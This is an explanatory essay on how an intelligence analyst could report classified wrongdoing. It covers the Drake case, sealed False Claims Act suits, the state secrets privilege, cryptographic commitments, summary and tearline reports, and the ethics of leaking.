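In February 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an internal review of 190 reprisal cases at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found for the employee in only one, which took 742 days. The review was unpublished, so outsiders could not check how its staff chose the cases or whether they counted settlements and withdrawn complaints. Weak complaints alone are unlikely to explain one success in 190, but the figure is not a reliable guide to an employee's chances today because Congress has since strengthened the law.

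### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, who became a senior NSA official in 2001, told his superiors and the agency's lawyers that its warrantless surveillance was illegal. He also objected to Trailblazer, an expensive project for analysing intercepted communications, because he believed the NSA had a cheaper system that protected privacy better.

In September 2002 three former NSA employees and a House Intelligence Committee staff member complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general. Drake did not sign the complaint but gave investigators extensive evidence. They finished their audit in December 2004 and found that the NSA was using resources inefficiently and might be building a less capable system at greater cost. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006.

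By then Drake had begun corresponding with a Baltimore Sun reporter, though he said he gave her only unclassified information. The FBI was already investigating who had told the New York Times about the warrantless surveillance. In 2007 agents searched the homes of the four people who had signed the Trailblazer complaint, and later Drake's, though he was not the source of the Times story.

In April 2010 prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies, including five counts of keeping national defence information, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. His lawyers said some of the documents related to his work with the inspector general. In June 2011, days before trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and called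 the long delay before the indictment "unconscionable". Drake had already lost his clearance and his career, and was working in an Apple store.

The government may have prosecuted Drake for reasons other than his cooperation with the inspector general. He had also contacted a reporter, and the charges concerned documents that agents said they had found at his home and statements he had made to them. But John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had helped expose Drake's role to the Justice Department and had improperly destroyed records relevant to his defence. In 2016 the Office of Special Counsel found enough substance in Crane's allegations to call for an investigation. If the allegations are true, Drake's use of an official channel helped investigators find him.

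Drake's case began before the modern reprisal laws, but those laws might not have prevented it. Section 3234 covers personnel actions such as dismissal and demotion, and does not list criminal investigations or prosecutions. The newer duty to tell the intelligence committees about referrals might not have helped either, because it applies to allegations against an employee, and a leak investigation often begins before anyone has named a suspect.

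## Submissions under seal

Federal courts are separate from the executive branch and Congress, and a judge can accept a complete report under seal, which means that only the court or a named recipient may open it. The seal keeps the report out of the public file, but it does not give anyone clearance to read it, and the rules on classified information still apply to everyone who handles it.

### A fraud suit under seal

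The False Claims Act lets a private person, known as a relator, sue someone for defrauding the government. The relator sues in the government's name and, if the suit succeeds, receives a share of the money, whether or not the government joins the case. The analyst could not use the act to stop an illegal surveillance programme, because it covers false claims for government money. But she could sue a contractor that had charged her agency for a filter to screen out protected people's calls, knowing that the filter did not work.

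She would first file her complaint with a federal court under seal, without giving the contractor a copy. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, she must also send the government her complaint, along with a written disclosure that sets out nearly all the important evidence she has. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 932* explains that this disclosure goes to both the Attorney General and the local U.S. Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for the district.

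The Department of Justice (2011) says the complaint must stay sealed for at least 60 days while the government investigates. The government can ask for more time "for good cause", and only the judge sees the affidavits supporting that request, according to the Southern District of New York's *US by Dept. of Defense v. Caci Intern. Inc* (1995). Repeated extensions often keep a complaint sealed for years.

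The government then decides whether to take over the case. If it does, it asks the court to unseal the complaint, but its earlier filings stay sealed, according to Justice Department guidance. If it declines, the relator can continue alone. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that violating the seal does not automatically require a judge to dismiss the suit.

For the analyst, this procedure has an advantage over an ordinary complaint to an inspector general, because the government must investigate and justify any delay to a judge. The seal also lets investigators gather evidence before the contractor knows about the suit.

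But Congress designed the seal to protect fraud investigations, not classified information. The complaint passes through a clerk's office and at least two Justice Department offices, where staff may not be cleared to receive classified information. The analyst would be safer filing an unclassified complaint and asking the department how to deliver the classified evidence. Most federal courts also require a relator to have a lawyer, and she could not yet tell hers the classified details.

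### The state secrets privilege

Even if every document reaches the judge safely, the government may be able to end the case by invoking the state secrets privilege, a court-made rule that lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains the case.

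The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. A contractor cannot claim the privilege, but the government can intervene to claim it in a suit between private parties. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. The judge may read the documents privately, but should not insist on it if the government's explanation is enough to establish the danger.

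Once the judge accepts the government's claim of privilege, no amount of need for the evidence can overcome it. The case may continue without the evidence, but the judge may dismiss it if the plaintiff can no longer prove their case or the defendant can no longer present a fair defence. Under an older rule from *Totten v. United States* (1876), a court must also dismiss a suit whose very subject is a state secret.

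*Reynolds* shows the risk of accepting the government's word. The widows of three men killed in a 1948 B-29 bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said it would reveal a secret mission and secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the claim without reading the report. After the report became public, the families alleged that it contained no such secrets and that the Air Force had lied, according to Secrecy News' *Original 1953 "State Secrets" Ruling Disputed* (2003).

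The Supreme Court declined to reopen the case. A district judge later reasoned that the report might still have revealed something about developments in Air Force engineering. That is a possible justification, but the families said the Air Force had given a different one in 1953.

### Nira Schwartz and the missile-defence suit

Nira Schwartz worked for the defence contractor TRW from September 1995 to March 1996. TRW was developing software to help an interceptor distinguish incoming missiles from decoys, under a subcontract from Boeing. She alleged that the companies knew the technology was fundamentally flawed, and that they falsified data and rigged a flight test. She also alleged that TRW fired her for complaining.

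Schwartz filed her complaint under seal. The government hired a research company to review the software, then convened a panel from three research institutions, including the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. The government decided not to join the suit, and Schwartz continued without it. The seal had worked as Congress intended, because the government had examined her allegations in detail before deciding.

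To defend itself, Boeing demanded 40 documents from government agencies in March 2002, and the government eventually withheld 38 of them as classified. TRW, also defending itself, demanded records from two of the institutions on the review panel, which withheld another 34 documents. The government did not dispute that the documents were relevant.

In *United States ex rel. Schwartz v. TRW, Inc*, Chapman (2002), a magistrate judge in California, ruled that classification alone was not a proper claim of the privilege. She noted that no department head had made a formal claim, although the government had had months to do so. She gave the government 60 days to file one or produce the documents. Before producing them, the government and the parties would have to agree on a protective order for handling classified material.

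By February 2003 the Justice Department had moved to dismiss the suit on state-secrets grounds. Representative Howard Berman and Senator Charles Grassley, who had written the modern version of the False Claims Act, objected. Berman's *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003) argues that at least some of the allegations could be tried without secret evidence, because congressional auditors had verified many of them in an unclassified report based mainly on public documents.

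Their argument is stronger for Schwartz's side than for the defendants'. Public documents might support an accusation of fraud while the evidence that could rebut it stays classified. In *White v. Raytheon* (2008), which Elsea and Liu describe, a Navy pilot's widow alleged that a faulty Patriot missile had killed her husband. The judge thought she might be able to make her case without privileged evidence, but dismissed it because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without it.

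Schwartz also brought a separate suit against Raytheon over another defence contract. A district court dismissed it, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005). The court relied on the government's interest in protecting military secrets and its broad power to dismiss False Claims Act suits brought on its behalf. It also held that Schwartz had not shown how the parties could litigate without privileged material. A relator can therefore follow the sealing rules and still lose the case without a court deciding whether the fraud happened.

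### When the whistleblower or the target sues

The privilege can also defeat a suit over reprisal. The FBI fired Sibel Edmonds, a translator, in March 2002 after she complained about poor work and security lapses. The Justice Department's inspector general later affirmed the substance of her complaints and found that the FBI had retaliated, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005). A judge dismissed her suit on state-secrets grounds, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2005. CBS News' *'Security' Blocks FBI Critic Case* reports that the trial judge said he could not fully explain his decision because doing so would expose secrets.

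Targets of secret surveillance face a similar problem. The Treasury Department accidentally gave a Muslim charity, the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a Top Secret document that allegedly proved the NSA had intercepted its communications. An appeals court read the document privately and ruled in 2007 that the state secrets privilege covered it. Without the document, the charity could not show that it had been a target.

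The charity then argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets judges review surveillance material privately, displaced the privilege. A district court agreed, but an appeals court ended the suit in 2012 because the government had not waived its immunity. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) the Supreme Court held that the act does not displace the privilege. People under surveillance who saw the analyst's report might therefore learn what had happened without gaining evidence they could use in court.

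### How a judge receives classified evidence

Ordinary electronic filing systems are not approved for classified documents, even under seal. In criminal cases, courts follow the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 and security procedures that the Chief Justice issued under it. The court appoints a security officer, usually a Justice Department specialist, who arranges clearances for court staff and approved places to store and read the material. Federal judges need no clearance, but their clerks do. No equivalent statute covers civil suits in general, though courts often use these arrangements there too.

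Anyone planning to give a court classified evidence should contact the security officer before submitting anything. The officer can arrange for a courier, a safe and a secure computer. But these arrangements do not authorize an employee to remove a document from her agency. She would still need the agency's permission, or a legal order, to deliver it.

In *White v. Raytheon*, the Secretary of the Army filed an unclassified declaration claiming the state secrets privilege and a classified one explaining the danger of disclosure in more detail. The judge read the classified declaration without the other party seeing it. This protects the information, but the judge hears only the government's account of why disclosure would be dangerous. The other party cannot point out that a supposed secret is already public or that a document does not support the government's claim.

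Judges can reduce that imbalance by separating secret passages from harmless ones, or by approving an unclassified summary. Some judges hesitate because harmless-looking pieces might form a "mosaic" that reveals the secret. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), which concerned a suspected CIA prison in Poland, the majority upheld the government's secrecy claim. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented and thought that courts should often examine the evidence themselves.

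### Clearing the complainant's lawyer

A lawyer who could read the evidence could help the judge test the government's claims, but the executive branch decides whether to give the lawyer access. In a criminal case, it has a reason to agree because it may lose the prosecution if it refuses. In a civil suit, keeping the complainant's lawyer out may help the government win. In the 2025–2026 complaint against the Director of National Intelligence, the complainant's lawyer depended on the Director's office for directions on what he could safely tell Congress.

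Judge Emmet Sullivan tried to limit that control in June 2002, in the case of a retired weapons scientist who wanted his lawyer to see classified parts of a book he had written. Sullivan rejected the government's claim that it alone could decide who sees classified information, without court review. Secrecy News' *Judicial Review of Access Determinations Upheld* (2002) quotes him calling the implications of the government's arguments "stunning".

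An appeals court reversed Sullivan in February 2003. Secrecy News' *February 2003 Archive* (2003) lists the headline "Attorney's access to classified info denied". The appeals court said Sullivan should first have tried to resolve the classification dispute by examining the material himself. He would need to decide whether the lawyer had a right to see it only if he could not resolve the dispute without the lawyer's help. This leaves a possible argument for access, but the analyst should not assume that hiring a lawyer or filing a suit will get her lawyer access to the compartment.

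### Proving what a report said without showing it

Cryptography offers a way to fix the contents of a report before anyone else may read it. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that someone calculates from a document and deposits, so that others can later check the document against it. The analyst could make one in five steps:

1. She finishes her report, *m*, and saves a version that she will not change.
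2. She generates a secret random value, *r*, on a computer approved for the report's classification, and joins it to the end of the report.
3. She runs the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. With the common function SHA-256, the commitment is *c* = SHA-256(*m* ‖ *r*), where ‖ means "joined to". It is 256 bits long, or 64 characters in the usual notation.
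4. She deposits *c* with someone who records the date, and keeps *m* and *r* in approved storage.
5. When a cleared recipient may read the report, she hands over *m* and *r*. The recipient repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches *c*.

Changing even a comma would almost certainly produce a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code. A match therefore shows that the report existed by the recorded date and has not changed since, provided the recipient can trust the date. It does not show that the report is true or who wrote it. The analyst could deposit commitments to ten contradictory reports and reveal only the one that later suited her, so the recipient should ask how many she made.

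The random value keeps outsiders from testing guesses. Suppose the report follows a standard form, and an outsider knows every word except the programme's name and the date. With 1,000 possible programmes and 3,650 possible dates, there are 3.65 million possible reports. An ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds and find the match. A secret random value of 256 bits gives each possible report about 10⁷⁷ versions, far too many to try. It also keeps the agency from using the code to test a deleted draft found on the analyst's computer.

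SHA-256 relies on limits on computing power. For information that must stay secret indefinitely, a Pedersen commitment hides the contents even from someone with unlimited computing power, because every possible report matches the code when paired with some random value. But someone with enough computing power could find a second report that matches and claim it was the original.

A commitment could make the urgent-concern procedure harder to abuse. An employee may go directly to the intelligence committees if the inspector general does not pass on her complaint accurately, but the committees may have no original to compare it with. If they held her commitment from the day she filed, they could check the copy they received. A redacted copy would fail the check, so she would need to commit to each paragraph separately, with a different random value for each.

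This use is only a possibility. Software developers routinely use hashes to check that files have not changed, but the urgent-concern statutes do not provide for depositing them, and a commitment goes beyond the bare notice that an employee may give a committee. An agency might also argue that a code derived from a Top Secret report is itself classified. That argument is weak if the code reveals nothing about the contents, but the analyst should still get written approval before sending it anywhere. Nobody can investigate the wrongdoing from the code alone, and if someone destroys the report or the random value, nobody can recover it from the code.

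### A public record of sealed surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) uses commitments in a larger design for the US courts. Judges often seal the orders that let investigators obtain people's data from technology companies, so that suspects do not find out, and some judges then forget to unseal them. Judge Stephen Smith had proposed publishing a cover sheet with basic facts about each order. The researchers looked for a way to let the public check more while revealing less.

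In their design, a judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that people can add to but not alter. The judge also posts the date when the seal expires, so the public knows when to ask for the order. An investigator who sends a request to a company posts a commitment to that request, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The argument could show, for example, that the email address in the request matches the one the judge approved, without revealing the address. The company posts similar evidence about the data it hands over.

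The courts could also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Each judge would split a figure, such as the number of orders he issued against Google, into twelve coded shares and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. The appeals courts would then compute the national total together. Nobody could recover a judge's figure without all twelve shares.

The researchers measured the costs on a computer with 16 processor cores:

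| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a request against one known order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking it against a set of 1,000 orders, without revealing which one matches | 338 milliseconds |
| Key needed to create proofs | Hundreds of megabytes |
| Adding figures from 1,000 judges through twelve appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |
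| Adding figures from 300 judges who all compute together | Nearly eight minutes |

These computing requirements are small for a court system that publishes surveillance figures once or twice a year. Answering more complicated questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. But the researchers simulated all the participants on one machine with random data, and started timing the appeals courts' work only after the shares had arrived. The results show that the mathematics is fast enough, but they don't show whether hundreds of courthouses could run the system reliably.

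The main weakness is that software cannot make people record what they do. Frankle and colleagues trust judges to post their orders honestly, and expect companies and investigators to report each other's omissions. If an investigator and a company collude, they can leave the ledger blank or post false entries that agree with each other. The analyst's surveillance programme could also stay invisible if the agency collected calls without asking a judge. Her report would still be necessary, but the ledger could help an investigator test it, because the agency could not backdate a commitment to an order that never existed.

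The researchers suggested extending the design to the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, had already proposed using cryptography to make secret law accountable. Both are proposals, although the 2018 team built and tested working software.

Such designs need careful checking. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) discusses an earlier system that also used commitments and a public log. Its designer focused on catching a dishonest authority, but later analysis found that anyone subject to the authority's decisions could falsely accuse it. A whistleblowing system with that flaw would be useless, because officials could dismiss every accusation as possibly fake.

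Later proposals have applied similar tools to other problems. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) would make police access to a locked device depend on approval from many other devices instead of one trusted authority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research in computer science and law, describes a system for reporting misconduct settlements that uses the parties' private data in joint calculations while keeping it confidential. This is closer to the analyst's problem, but an investigator can learn of a pattern across many settlements this way without learning what happened in any one of them.

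## Reports that give only a summary

An official who isn't allowed to open a sealed report can't use it. The analyst could instead send a summary-only report, which states that wrongdoing occurred and what kind it was but leaves out the classified details. More people could read it, but they would have less reason to believe it.

She could send a bare notice that a complaint exists, an unclassified letter with a classified annex, or a version of the full report written for readers with lower clearances.

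### A notice that a complaint exists

An inspector general can say more in a bare notice than an employee, who may state only that she made a complaint and when. When the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) alerted the House Intelligence Committee to the Ukraine complaint, he also said he considered it urgent and credible. He added that withholding the complaint did not appear consistent with past practice, because the Director had previously let Congress see even complaints that did not qualify as urgent concerns.

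A day later the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee demanded the complaint and the inspector general's findings "without delay and in their entirety". He could act without knowing the complaint's subject because the notice reported a missed deadline and included the opinion of someone who had read the complaint.

On 17 September the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) told the committee that he had asked to disclose "at the very least, the general subject matter" of the complaint, and that the acting Director had not authorized even that. His letter quoted the Director's general counsel as writing that the complaint did not concern conduct by a member of the intelligence community. The Inspector General added that it related to one of the Director's most important responsibilities to the American people. The two remarks did not reveal the subject, but together they let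 readers rule out most ordinary complaints about intelligence staff.

How seriously people take a bare notice also depends on who sends it. In February 2026 Senator Ron Wyden published a one-sentence letter to the CIA director, John Ratcliffe. It said only that Wyden had sent him a classified letter expressing deep concerns about CIA activities (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Expresses “Deep Concerns about CIA Activities” in Classified Letter*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's spokesperson said that Warner shared many of those concerns (Common Dreams, 2026).

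Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren* claims that every such warning from Wyden has eventually proved right. This is a commentator's tally, and vague warnings are easy to match to later scandals. Still, Wyden is the longest-serving member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and readers can check his record. An unknown analyst has neither his seniority nor a public record, so she needs an inspector general to vouch for her.

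### An unclassified letter with a classified annex

The 2019 complainant wrote a seven-page letter, unclassified once separated from its attachment, and a short classified appendix that gave more detail on some of the same facts. In the letter, the complainant alleged that White House officials had moved the transcript of the President's call to a computer system for especially sensitive material. The appendix identified the office that ran the system and the kind of intelligence it normally held. The letter also mentioned a sudden change of policy on assistance to Ukraine, while the appendix specified an order to suspend all US security assistance.

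An uncleared reader could therefore follow the allegation, and a cleared investigator would know where to look for evidence. The House committee released a declassified version the morning after it received the complaint, according to The Black Vault's *Whistleblower Complaint Against President Donald Trump Regarding Abuse of Power* (2019). This suggests little of the complaint needed to stay secret.

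The author risks officials later deciding that the letter was classified after all. The complainant prepared for this with a footnote that explained why the letter was unclassified, citing public sources and the ban on classifying information to conceal illegality. The complainant also argued that anyone who classified the letter afterwards should have to explain why. emptywheel's *Retroactive classification is a time tested government method for silencing whistleblowers* (2019) praises the justification and suggests that the complainant may have wanted to leave a record in case officials tried to classify the letter retroactively.

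The analyst would do better to submit both parts through a Top Secret system and ask the inspector general's office to separate them after a classification review, because a footnote would not undo a spill if she were wrong.

Her letter would also contain less than the 2019 complainant's. The 2019 complaint was mainly about a President's conduct, but hers is about what a secret programme does, so most of her evidence belongs in the annex.

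### A version at a lower classification

Intelligence agencies already rewrite secret reports for wider audiences. They call the shareable portion a tearline, after the line where someone could tear it from the rest of the page. By the official definition, a tearline gives the substance of a report "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 710*, authors who restrict a report's distribution should separate such details from its substance, where appropriate.

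A tearline can still be classified. For example, a Secret version of a compartmented Top Secret report could go to committee staff who have a Secret clearance and a need to know but no access to the compartment.

Tearlines work less well for reporting wrongdoing, because the secret method may itself be the crime. If an editor removed everything about how the analyst's programme collects calls, readers might learn only that the agency gathers foreign intelligence. That is accurate, but it would give nobody a reason to investigate. Her version has to state which rule was broken, how large the violation was and what managers knew, while leaving out the technique and the targets.

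Officials did something like this in 2012. Wyden wanted to speak publicly about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2012) reviewed three statements for him. Under the wording PolicyMic printed, he could say that "on at least one occasion" the secret surveillance court had held some collection "unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment", the constitutional limit on searches. Litvan (2012) noted in *Court Said Wiretap Violated Constitution’s 4th Amendment* that officials disclosed the finding without any details.

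The sentence established that a court had found a constitutional violation, which an unsupported allegation could not do. But readers could not tell whether the violation affected ten people or a million, or whether the agency had stopped.

In August 2013, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2013) released two of the court's opinions and part of a third, after President Obama had told its Director to declassify more. In the opinion dated 3 October 2011, the court found the privacy procedures lawful for the vast majority of the collection, so the 2012 sentence had also left out facts that helped the agency. A summary can mislead in either direction, and the executive branch decided which words Wyden could use.

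### When a summary is good enough

Criminal courts have a test for whether a summary can replace classified evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, the judge first decides which classified evidence the defendant may use. The government can then propose replacing that evidence with a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts it would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would, according to the act's text in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013).

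Suppose a defendant wants to use a secret cable showing that he was in Vienna on 3 May, the day of the alleged crime in Washington. A statement admitting that he was in Vienna that day would help him about as much as the cable, but a true summary saying only that he travelled in Europe that spring would not.

In a 2007 ruling in *United States v. Rosen*, the court said such substitutes should be judged by their fairness. It also held that a judge may not reconsider whether the original is properly classified, and must decide only whether the substitute would serve the defence as well as the original. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* adds that a substitute must not otherwise violate the defendant's constitutional rights.

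If the judge accepts no substitute for the classified information and the Attorney General still forbids its disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty on the prosecution. The government therefore has a reason to write a useful summary.

The urgent-concern statutes contain no equivalent test, but a summary would be adequate if it left an overseer substantially the same ability to decide whether to investigate as the full report would. This is less demanding than the courtroom test because the overseer is choosing a next step and can ask for more later. She doesn't need proof, but she does need to know whether the matter falls within her authority, whether it would be illegal if true, how the employee knows about it, how urgent it is, and where a cleared person can find the evidence.

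Warner complained in February 2026 that redactions kept him from judging credibility. A text can contain too little information to establish whether an allegation is true and still justify asking for the underlying report, as Democrats then did.

A judge can apply this test by comparing the summary with the original, but an overseer who receives only the summary cannot know what is missing. A prosecutor who offers an inadequate summary might also lose the case, while an agency that sends an overseer a uselessly vague one loses nothing. An inspector general who has read both versions could partly address this by certifying that nothing left out would change the decision, much as Christopher Fox's letter gave lawmakers the earlier findings on credibility.

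Agencies could also try the test on old complaints. One group of cleared staff would read the full reports, another would read the summaries, and both would decide which complaints to investigate. Agencies should compare the decisions case by case, because both groups could pick 12 of 20 complaints without picking the same ones.

### Measuring the leak

A form with fixed choices limits how much anyone can reveal through it. Suppose the analyst picks one of 8 categories of wrongdoing, one of 4 levels of severity, one of 16 offices and one of 52 weeks. There are 8 × 4 × 16 × 52 = 26,624 possible forms. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One form carries at most log₂ 26,624, or about 14.7, bits.

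A comments box would undo most of this, because four freely chosen letters have 456,976 combinations, or 18.8 bits, which is more than the rest of the form. Delivery time could add up to 2.8 bits if the recipient can see on which of seven days the form arrived. Each additional form can carry more information.

These figures are upper limits on how much information the form could reveal about anything. One can measure the risk to a particular secret by how much the form helps an outsider guess it. Suppose 20 equally likely programmes are spread over 8 agencies, and the outsider knows which agency runs each one. Before seeing the form, the outsider has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing which programme the complaint is about.

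If the form names the agency, the probability that it names a particular agency with *n* programmes is *n*/20, and the outsider then guesses the right programme with probability 1/*n*. The product is 1/20 for each agency, however many programmes it has, so the average chance of a correct guess across all eight agencies is 8 in 20. This is an eightfold increase, and since 8 = 2³, the leak is 3 bits.

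A low average chance can hide cases in which the report identifies the programme. If the NSA runs 13 of the programmes and the other seven agencies run one each, naming the NSA leaves 13 candidates, but naming any other agency identifies the programme. The form's designer could put those seven agencies under a single label, "other". With two labels, the outsider's average chance falls to 2 in 20, a leak of 1 bit, and even the worst case leaves seven candidates. But when the label is "other", the overseer doesn't learn the agency's name, which she may need in order to know whom to ask.

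### Why bits do not measure damage

Disclosing a single bit can do serious harm. If a foreign ministry is unsure whether the United States is listening to its telephones, a reliable "yes" is enough to make officials stop using them, even without the programme's name or any technical detail. This is why the Obama administration's order on classified information lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is itself classified. But a form could use all 14.7 bits on dates and office codes that no foreign government would find useful.

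Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret together. Suppose that, of the 20 programmes, five belong to the NSA, six intercept telephone calls and four began in January. Each fact alone leaves at least four candidates. But if only one programme fits all three descriptions, a report containing all three identifies it. A reviewer who checked each sentence separately could therefore approve a report that reveals the secret.

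The order's rule on compilations covers this case if the connection that the combined facts reveal meets the normal standards for classification. To apply the rule properly, a reviewer has to consider the whole report alongside earlier reports and what outsiders already know.

The rule is also easy to abuse. Almost any fact might reveal something when combined with another, so an agency could block a harmless complaint by citing a danger it will not describe. An inspector general could reasonably ask the agency to identify, in a secure room, the association that the summary would reveal. If officials cannot do so, their objection is weak.

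### The analyst's report at three levels

Suppose the analyst's full report names the programme, explains how it intercepts calls and lists 40 recordings that she checked. In 31 of them, someone in the United States was speaking on a call that the agency had no court order to intercept. At the lowest level of detail she would write:

> I submitted a complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general on 1 March.

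An unclassified letter might read:

> I have seen records showing that managers are breaking a federal law in an intelligence activity. The violations are serious and continuing, and an agency lawyer has warned the managers about them. The inspector general has the evidence in a classified annex.

A Secret version could go further:

> Since January, an NSA programme has intercepted the calls of people in the United States without the court orders the law requires. I checked 40 recordings and found 31 violations. Managers continued the collection after an agency lawyer objected on 10 February. The full report gives the programme's name, technique and targets.

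| What an overseer needs to know | Notice | Unclassified letter | Secret version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it within the committee's authority? | Unclear | Yes, an intelligence activity | Yes, NSA surveillance |
| Would it be illegal if true? | Unknown | The analyst says so, without naming the law | Yes, interception without required court orders |
| How does the analyst know? | Unknown | She saw records | She checked 40 recordings |
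| How urgent is it? | Unknown | Serious and continuing | Continuing since January despite a lawyer's objection |
| Where is the evidence? | Probably with the inspector general | In the inspector general's annex | In the full report |

The notice protects nearly everything about the programme, but it fails the overseer's test. The letter gives a committee good reason to demand the annex, but it is weak evidence because a mistaken or malicious employee could write the same three sentences. The Secret version is more believable, largely because it contains claims that an investigator could disprove by listening to 40 recordings.

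That version also reveals the most. A hostile intelligence service that obtained it would learn that the NSA was intercepting calls inside the United States, but not how or whose. Even the letter may reveal more than it states. If the analyst signs it and her employer is public knowledge, she has identified the agency, which leaks 3 bits.

The longer version would also stay Top Secret until an official with the authority to lower its marking approved the change. The inspector general should request that approval so that she does not have to ask the programme's managers. The letter contains more than a bare notice, so she should send it through the urgent-concern procedure.

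The letter with its annex is probably the best of the three for a first approach to a committee. It gives uncleared staff enough information to see that the matter deserves attention, while keeping the evidence with people authorized to read it.

### The Fields disclosure

Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) is a 12-page letter, dated 5 October, from lawyers for Fields, a former FBI intelligence analyst. It presents her allegations of illegality to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee's immigration subcommittee. Senator Alex Padilla, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, released a redacted version the next day.

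Fields had worked on counterterrorism, including as the FBI's liaison at a CIA centre, before becoming a supervisor in Los Angeles. She alleges that in early 2025 Emil Bove, then acting deputy attorney general, told FBI leaders there to investigate people protesting against immigration enforcement at federal buildings. She also says she was told that President Trump had ordered an investigation of protesters in nearby Alhambra after seeing a video (Los Angeles Times, *FBI whistleblower alleges Trump ordered investigations of L.A.-area immigration protesters*, 2026). She says the FBI reassigned her after she took her concerns outside her chain of command, and she later resigned.

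The White House and the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles deny the allegations. Much of her account of the orders is second-hand, and she is not sure whether the investigations at federal buildings formally began. But she names senior officials and describes particular conversations, including one that she says took place shortly before a regular four o'clock meeting. Investigators can question those people and check their calendars. These checks are especially important because she says supervisors encouraged staff not to put things in writing.

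Her case is only a partial example of reporting from a secret workplace, because the alleged misconduct was not itself secret. She had a background in classified work, but the protests were public and the alleged abuse was an order to investigate them, so she could give Congress a detailed account without explaining a classified programme. The public version omits the supervisor's name, which is a different kind of omission from leaving out a secret technique. The surveillance analyst has to leave out the details that would make her account equally convincing.

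## Whether failed channels can justify a wider disclosure

Suppose the analyst has followed the rules by reporting the surveillance programme to the Defense Department's inspector general, asking for security direction and telling a committee that her complaint exists. Six months later the interception continues and nobody has replied, so she thinks about calling a reporter. US law would give her no public-interest defence, but that does not settle whether the call would be wrong. Some other legal systems do consider whether official channels failed.

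The argument for letting her speak has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state may keep secrets, and make its employees keep them, because secrecy benefits the public.
2. Secrecy that hides serious wrongdoing does not have that benefit.
3. The people authorized to hear about the wrongdoing have failed to deal with it.
4. An employee may therefore tell someone who is not authorized, if she reveals no more than she needs to.

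These premises do not establish the conclusion. Even if keeping a secret is no longer justified, revealing it may still hurt people, and the premises do not show that the decision to reveal it is the employee's to make.

### Why a duty of secrecy binds anyone

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, explains what is wrong with leaking in a democracy as "political vigilantism". The leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power, and so fails to respect a division of power that citizens settled together. Delmas does not think a broken promise explains the wrong, because a promise to conceal a murder binds nobody. She also rejects disloyalty as the explanation, since people can leak out of concern for their country. On her view, the duty of secrecy is weighty in a democracy and weak or absent under a dictatorship.

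A defender of secrecy could say that the duty of secrecy exists to stop employees from weighing the reasons case by case. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls such duties exclusionary. Delmas replies that people keep some right to judge even the law when it demands something objectionable. That is right, but secrecy would be useless if employees reconsidered the duty whenever they disliked a policy, so the duty gives way only when the wrongdoing is serious.

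### What the secret is hiding

Even an illegal programme may use an interception technique that deserves protection, so the premise about wrongdoing supports revealing the violations but not how the technique works.

Writers disagree about how bad the hidden conduct must be to justify disclosure. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), requires an abuse of public authority. Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, would also cover substantial "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance" that breaks no law. Delmas includes programmes that involve no wrongdoing but the public ought to debate. One of her examples is the count of war casualties that Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, leaked among more than 750,000 documents she gave to the publisher WikiLeaks. The White House had denied having the count.

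Delmas's version is the hardest to defend, because deciding what the public ought to debate is close to the political judgement that elected officials claim for themselves. The surveillance analyst's case does not depend on Delmas's version, because she alleges that managers are breaking a particular law.

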